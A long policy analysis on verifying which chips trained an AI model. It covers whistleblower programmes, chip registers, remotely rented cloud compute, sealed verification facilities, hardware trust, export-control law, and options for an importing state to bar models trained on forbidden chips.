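Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three prominent models and found 287 for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These figures probably exclude many others who might notice a violation, such as data centre maintenance staff.

Staff may be the best source for checking the chip claim. Engineers tune training software for particular hardware, so many of those who worked on M would know whether it was trained on Hopper or Blackwell. If 287 people knew and each had an independent one in 200 chance of telling the verifier, the chance that at least one did would be 76 per cent. If only 30 carefully chosen people knew, it would be 14 per cent. Real employees' decisions are not independent, since they share a boss and fear the same police, so the true chances could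 be much lower.

A whistleblower programme is meant to make each person more likely to speak up. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements. Employees would meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make them harder to silence, and could receive rewards. Interviews can also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, because people lying as a group have to give consistent accounts. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments might abuse them.

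These programmes need little new technology, and they also protect the technical checks, since tampering with sensors takes people, who could report it. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on them when the stakes are high, because a state can keep the relevant staff away from the verifier or employ only people it trusts. M's developer is in a country that might treat talking to foreign inspectors as treason. Baker and colleagues add that AI tools may reduce the number of people needed for a training run, leaving fewer possible witnesses.

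Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the developer's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But publishing the evidence may expose an agency's sources or methods, a problem Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. A government may therefore be sure of a violation but have no evidence it is willing to share.

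### What a register would have shown

In February 2026, a US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips and that the chips were in Inner Mongolia. Outsiders had only the official's word for this. Nine months later, DePue's tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash supported the claim about Blackwell chips, but not the claim about their location.

Because of the US export ban, any Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia must have come through a buyer somewhere else. With a chip register, inspectors could have sampled that buyer's chips, found that some were missing, and identified which sale to examine. Sampling wouldn't have led them to Inner Mongolia, and it would have failed if the buyer had never been in the register or had shown inspectors convincing substitutes.

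The White House's July 2026 claim about Moonshot concerned servers in Thailand. The Blackwell trace in Kimi K3 can't establish where the servers were. If the chips were legally in Thailand, a register of their locations would have been accurate, so it would have needed to name the customer to be useful.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that operates Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, has faced suspicion over both where its chips are and who uses them. US officials investigated whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export rules. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could test a claim of diversion by checking whether the chips were there. Even if they were all in place, the inspection would not show who had been using them. The same question remains unanswered for the 36,000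 Blackwell chips in Malaysia that the Wall Street Journal reported on.

### Training in one country for a developer in another

A developer that rents chips can be in a different country from them. Suppose M's developer rents 8,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Its engineers log in from home, upload the training data and start the run, then download the weights ninety days later. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, which can be copied in less than an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. No chip has crossed a border. The owner's inventory is accurate, location checks are correct, and an inspector would find every chip in its rack.

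A chip register also needs to record who used each chip and for how long. Cloud providers already have most of this information in their billing records. However, the customer named on the bill may be a subsidiary or a broker, and the provider may not know what its customer is running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report suspicious use. A provider that reported a violation would then be less likely to have taken part in it, and one that didn't would have to explain why. Every country with large amounts of AI compute would have to join, or customers could rent chips elsewhere.

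US export law was developed for goods that cross borders, so it was unclear whether it covered remote use of a chip. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, was written to let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports. The department's November 2026 rule also covers some remote access, but only when suppliers know that a restricted customer will get the computing power. Its effect therefore depends heavily on how carefully suppliers check their customers.

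The provider's usage records may be the importing state's most valuable evidence. They could show that an account linked to M's developer had 8,000 Blackwell chips during the months when the developer was supposedly training on Hopper. But the state would first need to know which provider to ask, and that provider's government would have to let the provider answer.

### Time and money

Estimates of how long these measures would take vary with how much new hardware they need:

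| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Could begin immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| New devices outside the chip, such as network monitors | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor fitted to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
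| New security features inside chips | Several years to reach a meaningful share of AI compute | Harack and colleagues |
| Replacing 4 million H100s that have insecure features | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

The estimate of several months for new devices, the most optimistic in the table, covers designing, building and installing simple equipment. Harack and colleagues say elsewhere that the cost and difficulty of network monitoring at full scale are still unknown. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. The $120 billion figure is the number of chips multiplied by $30,000, and is meant to show the scale of the problem if the security features of existing chips could not be repaired.

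Spending so far has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for devices that attach a secure processor to AI chips. They also identified funding announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general, which was expected to total $2 million to $10 million.

The importing state can't wait for the methods in the later rows of the table, and those in the earlier rows depend on cooperation. It could ask M's developer for a list of its chips, a visit and interviews, and treat a refusal as a bad sign. It has less to offer a Malaysian cloud company that has promised its customers confidentiality, and the records that would show who trained M would also reveal what the company's other customers were doing.

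## What verification exposes and how secrets could be protected

Like the Malaysian cloud company, M's developer and its home government have secrets to protect. The developer would have to show how it built M to a government whose own companies may compete with it, and the home government would have to let foreigners near data centres that may also do military work. Shavit's rule that a refusal counts as a sign of guilt works only if an honest developer can agree to verification without exposing secrets it needs to keep.

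### What there is to lose

Weights are usually the most valuable secret, because anyone with a copy can use the model without paying to train it. The importing state already has M's finished weights, but earlier checkpoints could still be sensitive. For example, one might date from before the developer trained M to refuse dangerous requests.

The training data may include licensed or private material. The code and settings could help a competitor get the same results with less compute. Competitors can tell what a developer is planning from how many chips it has and how it divides them between projects. Cloud providers also have to protect their customers' work, and governments may want to hide where their data centres are.

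Baker and colleagues think declaring how a company used its chips is much more sensitive than listing the chips it owns, because weights and algorithms are directly useful to a competitor. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the same risk didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Who would see what

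| Evidence | Who would see what, without protection | Main secret at risk | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A regulator sees totals for chips, days, operations and perhaps tokens | Compute strategy | Confidential filing |
| Traces in the weights | Anyone with the file can search it | Weights, unless already released | None, since the test needs the file |
| Replay of a training transcript | The verifier sees data, code, settings and checkpoints | Nearly everything about the run | Sealed facility |
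| Zero-knowledge proof | The verifier sees commitments and the proved statement | Very little | Built into the method |
| Logs kept by chips | Inspectors see hashes, then the weights and transcripts that explain them | Weights, data and code | Sealed facility for the explanation |
| Signed chip reports and location checks | The verifier sees the chip model, software versions and rough location | Data-centre locations | Agreed limits on what chips send |
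| Site inspection | Inspectors see buildings, equipment, cables and security systems | Locations and security weaknesses | Escorts |
| Power sensors | The verifier sees when chips are busy | Compute strategy | Inspectors read the logs on site, under supervision |
| Network taps | The verifier sees samples of the data passing between chips | Weights, data and customers' work | Jointly vetted devices that pass on only hashes |
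| Cloud usage records | The verifier sees every customer's name, chips and hours | Customers' business | Yes-or-no searches |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers hear whatever employees know | Code and methods | Agreed list of questions |

More informative evidence about a training run generally exposes more of the developer's secrets. A declaration reveals little, but the developer could have made it up. Replaying the run is far harder to fake, though it requires giving the verifier almost everything that a competitor would want to steal.

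*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors counting chips could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. It cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. Members of the treaty let one another fly over their territory to observe it, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

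### Fingerprints in place of files

The simplest protection is for the developer to keep the files and give the state only commitments to them, such as hashes. The state can learn nothing useful about M's 400 gigabytes of weights from their hash.

Short files are easier to guess. If a settings file has only a few million plausible versions, the state can hash them all and look for the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

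Lists of hashes can also leak information. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, which derives the seed from the training data, the prover hashes each document separately. Anyone with the list could hash a particular book and check whether it was in the training data, provided the developer had stored the book in the same form. Publishers considering a copyright claim could use this, so the developer would want to keep the list as private as the data.

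To learn whether the developer's claims are true, though, somebody still has to examine the files.

### A sealed facility, step by step

Baker and colleagues propose examining the files in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that a lot of information can enter and very little can leave. Each side controls the part of the facility that protects its own interests. Applied to M, their arrangement could work like this:

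1. The state supplies the chips and other equipment, installs them in a room and guards them against tampering. The developer, or someone it trusts, controls the space around that room. It blocks outside connections and may need to enclose the room in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that stops radio signals.
2. The developer brings in its data, code and checkpoints. The state's machines hash the files and compare the results with the developer's earlier commitments, and compare the last checkpoint with the file at the border.
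3. The state chooses stretches of the run at random. It does this only now, so that the developer can't prepare those stretches specially.
4. The state's operators re-run the stretches and test the record for signs of forgery. The developer's staff supervise them and check that the screens show only what they should.
5. The result leaves the room, perhaps as a single "pass" or "fail". The developer's staff check the message and make sure that nobody leaves with a storage device.

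Scher and Thiergart note that in a data centre trusted by both sides, the verifier may find it hard to tell whether it is examining the right model. The comparison in the second step deals with this problem because the state already has the relevant model.

The facility could be much smaller than the cluster that trained M. The 22 random re-runs for M, which take a little over two days on 8,000 chips, would take about two and a half weeks on 1,000. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost around $850,000, compared with $35 million for the whole run. The state would also have to buy the chips, but it could reuse them for other developers.

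Someone could still bribe an operator or a guard. Baker and colleagues reply that developers already accept this risk in their own data centres.

### When each side suspects the other's equipment

M's developer might suspect that the state has hidden a transmitter in the servers. The developer doesn't have to rule this out, because it controls the walls and everything that passes through them. This control is the main advantage of a sealed room over a device installed in the developer's own data centre. But the shielding may not be perfect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) lists power lines and heat among the ways machines can signal from a closed building.

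The state's own machines will run the developer's code, which could attack the state's software and change the result, or skip the training and copy in finished weights hidden in the supposed training data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer divide its program into standard parts, such as running the model, calculating the gradient and updating the weights. The state would then run each part in isolation, connect the parts with its own software, and check the gradient calculation against one that it knows to be correct.

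The chips are harder to deal with. To replay the training accurately, the state needs the same type of chip the developer used. If a company in the developer's country made those chips, they might contain a hidden function that detects the test and returns the expected answer. The state could ask the developer to convert its code for chips the state trusts, but the state would then have to accept larger differences in the results, which would make forgery easier.

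The state could also simulate the suspect chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so simulating one hour of one chip's work would take a single chip more than a year. A small test using this method could expose a chip that gives false answers, but the method couldn't replace the replay.

### Chips that both sides trust

Some checks need equipment inside the developer's data centre, in a room that neither side can control alone. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart random samples of the equipment and comparing them with the agreed design, as with network taps. To check a chip, engineers remove its layers one by one and photograph them with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but engineers can save time by using a separate copy for each layer.

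A match shows that the factory followed the design, but the design itself might contain a back door. Engineers would have to study the design too, but the chipmaker has secrets of its own and might not want to show it to them. Ilhan and others concluded in a 2026 survey, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the chemistry of a few transistors or swap a component inside the chip's package, and a software update could not repair the chip.

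The isolated areas in some existing chips offer a cheaper alternative to a sealed room, because two parties can put secret files into one and agree in advance which program will run on them. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent when running a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. It adds that manufacturers achieved this partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks.

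*Double Blind Evals* (2026) applies the idea to safety audits. Each party checks the chip's signed report itself, so it doesn't have to trust another party's verdict, but every party still has to trust the chipmaker.

Some risks remain even when a report is genuine. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that isolation doesn't stop a program from sending data over the network, so the parties also have to examine what the program does. An operator could show different records to different readers, or present an old record as the current one. If two countries were checking M, they could detect the first deception by comparing the hashes of the records they received.

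### Answers limited to yes or no

The size of the answers limits how much can leak. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, so nobody could extract M's 400 gigabytes of weights that way.

Training settings contain much less information than weights, so a few answers could reveal them. The state could identify a learning rate from a million possible values with 20 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the rate is above a certain value. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the agreed software also restrict what the tests can do. For example, it could let tests run the model but not read individual weights. Letting the developer read the questions would protect its secrets further, but it would also help a dishonest developer prepare for the tests.

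A bare "fail" result is also a poor basis for action. M's developer couldn't tell whether a forgery or a faulty server had caused it, and the importing state would have no evidence to show a court or an ally. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only then request more detailed results. Even a few kilobytes of results could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

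Human auditors could investigate more flexibly, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues mention a proposal to physically isolate volunteer auditors. They also consider AI auditors, whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards, but say it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The agency said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The agency cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting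 documents.

The agency didn't name the experts. It also referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips (The Independent, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). The Chip Security Act was already before Congress. A WeChat account reportedly linked to China's state broadcaster also claimed that hardware back doors could let someone switch off the H20 remotely (dientuungdung.vn, *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*).

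Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Its trade association later argued against adding such controls when it questioned the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act.

Tracking and remote shutdown are different functions, though they were conflated in the dispute. A location check only requires the chip to answer a message. Customers can at least read the code of Nvidia's later Fleet Intelligence tool. A remote off-switch is more dangerous, because a hostile government or a thief with the right key could use it to shut down a data centre.

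Some verification proposals include something like an off-switch, using chips that stop or slow down unless they regularly receive signed permission. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could be abused and mention designs that require several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a version in which the developer's own chips grant the permission, so the verifier would learn which chips were running but couldn't stop them.

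The dispute's effect on sales is hard to judge. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that in 2026 Nvidia was selling China only small numbers of the more powerful H200 and Beijing was slow to approve purchases. Beijing might also have wanted to favour Chinese chipmakers. But Chinese officials had treated a US proposal to track chips as a reason to distrust chips already on sale, and M's developer might face the same suspicion at home if it let Nvidia's chips report on its work.

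### Monitoring ordinary computing

Verification could also threaten civil liberties. A system that checks what computers are doing could spread from AI developers to universities, small companies and home computers, and governments could use its records for other purposes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could "centralize information and power".

Shavit responds by proposing to monitor only specialised chips in data centres and leave personal devices alone. Curtis and Wyckoff, who summarise his design in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, add that the design depends on consent, since a country or data centre can refuse inspectors at any time. They also say that, because of this limit, the system would not cover small models for facial recognition or weapons targeting, or models that already exist.

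The limit also needs updating. Baker and colleagues note that consumer products may match the computing power of today's industrial chips in a few years, so a fixed threshold would gradually bring home computers under the rules. They avoid this by defining their threshold as a number of chips that are high-end at the time.

Excluding home computers doesn't protect people whose data passes through a monitored data centre. To replay a company's work, a verifier might need stored medical records or customers' conversations with a chatbot, but some AI companies promise certain customers not to store anything. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, and exempting small customers. They estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model, so the main objection is privacy.

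### Where secrecy weakens the evidence

Deleting data quickly protects customers but also helps forgers. If a verifier keeps the files for years, a developer risks having future tests expose a forgery that passes today's. Baker and colleagues mention this as a possible deterrent for stored programs. For M, the state could ask the developer to preserve the training record but let it delete its customers' conversations.

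Encryption causes a similar conflict, because it hides the traffic between chips from network taps as well as from thieves. The developer could give the keys only to analysis chips that it supervises. Alternatively, it could turn off encryption during normal operation, but this would make its weights easier to steal.

A developer that protects its secrets can also look like it is hiding a violation. It might overwrite the spare rows in its weights file only to hide its hardware plans from competitors, but a developer with forbidden chips would want to erase the same evidence.

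The completeness claim creates the sharpest conflict, because the state has to account for work unrelated to M that the chips did for other customers. Ansari cites an assessment that verifiers can't yet check workloads in detail without seeing customers' code or data. The Malaysian provider could load its billing records into a sealed machine, and the state could ask whether any company on a list had rented Blackwell chips, without learning the other customers' names. But if M's developer had rented the chips through a subsidiary the state didn't know about, the answer would be no, and the state couldn't browse the records for anything odd.

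### Where one design serves both

An early commitment is the clearest example of a measure that both protects secrets and prevents forgery. Better security software would also help with both, since a system that stops the developer from tampering with chip logs could make the weights harder to steal.

Cankaya and colleagues propose applying commitments to all data entering or leaving a data centre. A device would hash the data and send only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, would give the developer a copy of every message sent to the verifier. The developer could then confirm that the hashes were correct and that the device was sending nothing else. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and ask the developer to explain the traffic behind them in a sealed facility. If the developer had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records,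 checking 3,200 random picks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The developer could try to hide messages in the technical labels attached to network traffic, some of which have to contain random values. The device would overwrite these values, but whoever chose the new ones could hide messages in them too. To prevent this, each side would commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two so that neither side could control the result. Neither would have to trust a processor made by the other.

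Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret training out of the building, provided there was no other way out, but it wouldn't detect the training directly.

The biggest remaining gap is in the text a model sends to its users. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it repeats the model's work, the developer can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could send out 40 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to smuggle out M's weights in less than a day. With 8,000 chips, it would take a little over three weeks.

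Developers would have to make their chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable to close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published software for this in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact repeatability would leave less room for hidden messages. If developers extended it to training, it would also remove the tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning.

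## Could a border rule on models rest on this evidence?

The importing state has so far asked about one model. It could also pass a general law that keeps out every model trained on forbidden chips. Such a law would ban a product because of how it was made, while allowing an identical product made another way. Governments considered a ban of this kind in the early 1990s to protect the ozone layer.

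### Goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as CFCs. Article 4 covers trade with countries outside the treaty, and its fourth paragraph raised the question of whether to bar products made with these chemicals but not containing them. For example, a factory could clean a circuit board with a CFC solvent that would evaporate before the board reached customs.

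Such products were far from what the treaty mainly regulates. The amended text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), applies to "controlled substances", a term that excludes any chemical in a manufactured product unless the product is just a container for transporting or storing it. The definition therefore covers coolant in a drum but not in a finished refrigerator. The circuit board is even further from the definition because it contains no coolant or solvent.

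In November 1993, the parties decided that it was "not feasible" to ban or restrict such imports "at this stage" (UN Environment Programme, *Decision V/17*, 1993). They asked the expert panel that had studied the matter to look at it again at regular intervals. They recorded no reason in the text of the decision. Lack of evidence was probably part of the reason, since an inspector with two clean circuit boards would have had trouble telling which one had been made with CFCs.

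M might be an easier case than the circuit board, because its weights file may still contain a trace of the chips that initialised it. But developers left such traces because they didn't know anyone could read them. A ban would give them a reason to overwrite the traces, which takes a few seconds. The ozone panel could hope for better tests by its next review, but the importing state should expect its best test to get worse once it announces the law.

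The parties to the Montreal Protocol could manage without the ban because the treaty also limits how much of each chemical its members produce. The equivalent for AI is to control the chips, which is roughly what the United States now does, after first trying to control the models as well.

### The US control on weights

The US tried to control exports of models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the diffusion rule. It created a new category of controlled goods for model weights. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) explains that the category covered models whose training took 10^26 operations or more and whose developers kept the weights private.

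Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, or to hand them to someone else within a country. BIS would presume it should refuse a licence if the recipient was based outside 19 listed places (the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan).

The rule also covered models trained abroad. US export law already applied to some foreign goods made with American technology, and BIS extended this to AI. If a data centre outside the United States produced the weights on chips or servers under US export control, the weights came under US control too. The law treated the cluster as a "plant" and the weights as its product. The controls still applied if the model was fine-tuned or its weights were rounded. So the legal status of a model trained in, say, Malaysia depended on which chips had trained it, which is what M's importing state wants to establish.

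M would not have needed a US licence, because its declared compute is a fifth of the 10^26-operation threshold. A model above that threshold trained on Nvidia chips would have needed one before its developer could sell the weights to the importing state, even if neither country had any other connection to the United States.

BIS made two large exceptions. Models with published weights were exempt, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing its weights, which would make them available even to recipients BIS would have refused. A closed model was also exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on common benchmarks, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. Applying this second exception meant estimating how much compute a given level of capability requires, and Epoch AI's estimates of that kind can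 be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

BIS asked for little proof about the models. A developer could classify its own model by following technical notes, or ask BIS to confirm that the model fell under the benchmark exception. Either way, the evidence began with the developer's own count of operations. BIS did warn cloud providers that training a covered model for a customer based outside the 19 places was a red flag. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

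The requirements for chips were much heavier. Approved data-centre operators had to report the chips at each facility twice a year, keep records for five years and have an outside assessor certify their security annually. Operators approved for a single country also had to explain how they could tell that no chip had left that country. BIS suggested response times from nearby servers as one method.

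Nobody found out how well the control on weights would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement was not a final decision, and the rule stayed in the federal code, unenforced, for another 18 months. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed both the category for weights and the claim over weights made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

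### The rule that replaced it

BIS did not replace it with a new control on models. The November rule lets data centres provide companies from China and other restricted countries with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, before suppliers need a licence. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). M's declared training took 720,000 chip-days, so a developer limited to 750 chips of the same speed would need 960 days to train M. Renting from several linked data centres would not help, because BIS adds their capacity together.

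The new rule relies on records about customers. A supplier that wants to show it had no knowledge of a forbidden customer must keep evidence of the data centre's checks on who owns and controls its clients. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures that include import restrictions, but these offer no way to check a particular model.

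The change of rule also matters for models that already exist. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside export law because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). From May 2025 it told exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that certain training in China or other arms-embargoed countries would use their chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. But days before the November rule, Tom's Hardware could find no law against Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad. A model that a Chinese company trained in Malaysia in early 2026 may therefore contain a Blackwell trace and still have been trained legally.

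More legislation may follow. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. They deal with chip sales, chip tracking, chipmaking equipment and remote access, and none would control models.

### What the law would forbid

An importing state that wanted to go further would first have to define exactly what it was banning, and its evidence is better suited to some definitions than others.

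The trace in the weights comes closest to supporting a ban on models trained on Blackwell chips. But developers in many countries use Blackwell chips legally, so the ban would have to single out developers from countries barred from buying them. Trade law limits how far a state can discriminate between countries. The state would also need a rule of origin for models that combine work from several countries.

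A ban on models trained on illegally obtained chips would fit the purpose better. To enforce it, the state would have to know where the chips were, who supplied them and what the law was at the time. DePue's group acknowledged in its report that the weights contain none of this information. The weights may not even identify the exact type of chip. Financial Express notes that Nvidia may legally sell the H200 to China and that the H100 leaves the same trace, so a model trained on smuggled H100s would pass as one trained on legal H200s.

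The simplest of these wordings, and the most favourable to the state, would ban models from restricted countries that were trained on Blackwell chips, no matter how the developer got access to the chips. The state could enforce the ban in at least three ways.

### A certificate for every model

In the strictest design, whoever brings a model into the country must show a certificate that it was trained only on permitted chips. The state presumes that a model without one broke the rule, so the burden of proof falls on the importer, who will pass it on to the developer. A good argument for this is that the developer has the records and the state doesn't.

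No one can yet issue a certificate that is strong evidence of which chips trained a model. Chips can sign a report that they are genuine, but the mechanisms that would show what they computed are still being researched. M's training is also finished, so its developer can't log it now. If the state accepts what developers can supply today, a declaration and some signed chip reports, M's developer can get a certificate even if it used Blackwell chips, since idle Hopper chips can sign reports too. If the state requires logs that tie the weights to the chips, M is kept out even if its developer is telling the truth. Either way, whether M gets in depends on how much evidence the state requires, not on which chips trained it.

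The state could instead accept certificates only from an independent company that has its own records, such as a cloud provider that rented out the chips. If M's developer had rented 8,000 Hopper chips, the provider could confirm from its bills that the developer used them for 90 days. The confirmation would be some evidence, because the provider would be risking its own business by lying. But the provider couldn't vouch for chips that the developer used elsewhere, and a developer that owned its chips would have no provider to certify their use.

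The presumption would also keep out many honest developers' models. Suppose that developers submit 500 models for entry and 50 of them break the rule. Ríos and colleagues found no recoverable sign of any chip for more than 40 per cent of the popular models they examined. If 40 per cent of the 450 compliant models lacked adequate records, the state would bar 180 of them. If half of the 50 violating models entered with false records, the state would bar the other 25. Only 25 of the 205 barred models, about one in eight, would have broken the rule.

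The shares in this example are guesses. Developers would keep better records if their sales depended on it, and the large companies would adapt fastest because they already have compliance staff. University groups and small firms that fine-tune other people's models would have the most difficulty, and they often can't document which chips trained the base model because its developer never disclosed them.

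The state could reduce the damage by applying the rule only to training runs that begin after a certain date, which would give developers time to set up their records. This would exempt M and every other model already in circulation.

### Testing the weights on suspicion

In the second design, models enter freely, officials test the weights when they have reason to suspect a violation, and the state now has to prove its case.

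The share of flags that are correct depends on how many models violate the rule as well as on how good the test is. Suppose that 50 of 500 models violate the rule, and that officials check all 500 with a test that catches 80 per cent of violating models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant ones. It would flag 40 violating models and 9 compliant ones, so 40 of the 49 flags would be correct. If developers then learned to remove the traces the test looks for, and it caught only 20 per cent of violations, it would flag only 10 violating models. Compliant developers would have less reason to change anything, so the 9 false flags would remain, and only 10 of the 19 flags would be correct.

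| | Test catches 80% of violations | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Violating models flagged | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Compliant models wrongly flagged | 9 of 450 | 9 of 450 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 49 (82%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Violating models among those not flagged | 10 of 451 (2%) | 40 of 481 (8%) |

In general, if a share b of models break the rule, the test catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share w of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is

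b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

With the weaker test, a flag alone would make a violation only slightly more likely than not. A clean result would lower the chance of a violation only from one in ten to one in twelve, so the state should never treat it as a certificate of compliance.

The 2 per cent false-positive rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be higher. Even if all 24 models that DePue used to check his method had been trained without Blackwell chips, classifying them all correctly couldn't rule out a rate of almost 12 per cent. At 12 per cent, the stronger test would wrongly flag 54 compliant models, and only 40 of its 94 flags would be right.

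Most of these errors would come from compliant developers that initialised a model on Blackwell chips but trained it on Hopper, or that inherited spare rows from another developer's base model. Chance matches would cause hardly any. A rival could also download a model, write Blackwell-style numbers into the spare rows and upload the result under the original name, so officials would need to test the file that the developer itself published and check its fingerprint.

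The calculation treats all flags as equally strong, but some are weaker than others. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, there is little doubt about which generation of chip initialised the model, but it is less certain that the same chips trained it. For a model with a weaker match, officials could be wrong about both.

Officials can make their flags more reliable by testing only the models they have reason to suspect. If they tested 100 models and 40 of them broke the rule, even the weaker test would flag 8 violating models and about 1 compliant one, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right. But they would catch only 8 of the 50 violations. The quality of the tip-offs would then matter more than the quality of the test, which would mainly confirm what officials already believed.

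The result for M depends on its age. A model from 2027 will probably carry no trace and will be allowed in. If M is older and the test finds a trace, the developer might argue that M inherited it from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The state can rule out that defense by making the law cover the base model too, but it must then apply the same standard to every company that builds on V4-Flash.

### A list based on intelligence

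In the third design, the government publishes a list of barred models based on whatever its agencies know. It doesn't have to find anything in the weights, so developers can't avoid the list by removing traces from their files. Once a model is listed, the developer bears the burden of proof but may not be allowed to see the evidence.

US officials have made allegations that could have supported such a list. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models, as Barik reports. That allegation and one an official made about DeepSeek in February were both consistent with the traces DePue reported in November. In both cases a list would have come months before the public test and, as far as anyone can tell, would have been right about the generation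 of chip. But these are only two cases, and outsiders can check an allegation this way only when the developer publishes its weights and leaves the traces in.

Much intelligence doesn't identify a particular model. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared trade figures for April 2024 to June 2025. China had reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia had reported exporting only $600 million worth to China. The gap was consistent with the smuggling of about 150,000 H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI cautioned that customs data couldn't prove it. A government could use figures like these to argue for tighter controls on chip sales, but not to decide whether to put M on a list.

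Agencies may also disagree about how to act on the evidence. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had failed to blacklist Megaspeed. He said his own department, the State and Defence departments and the US Trade Representative had supported the step for months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigation in Singapore is still open. A list of models would face the same pressures. A government could keep a model off the list to protect a trade deal, or put it on to protect a domestic company, and outsiders who couldn't see the evidence couldn't tell.

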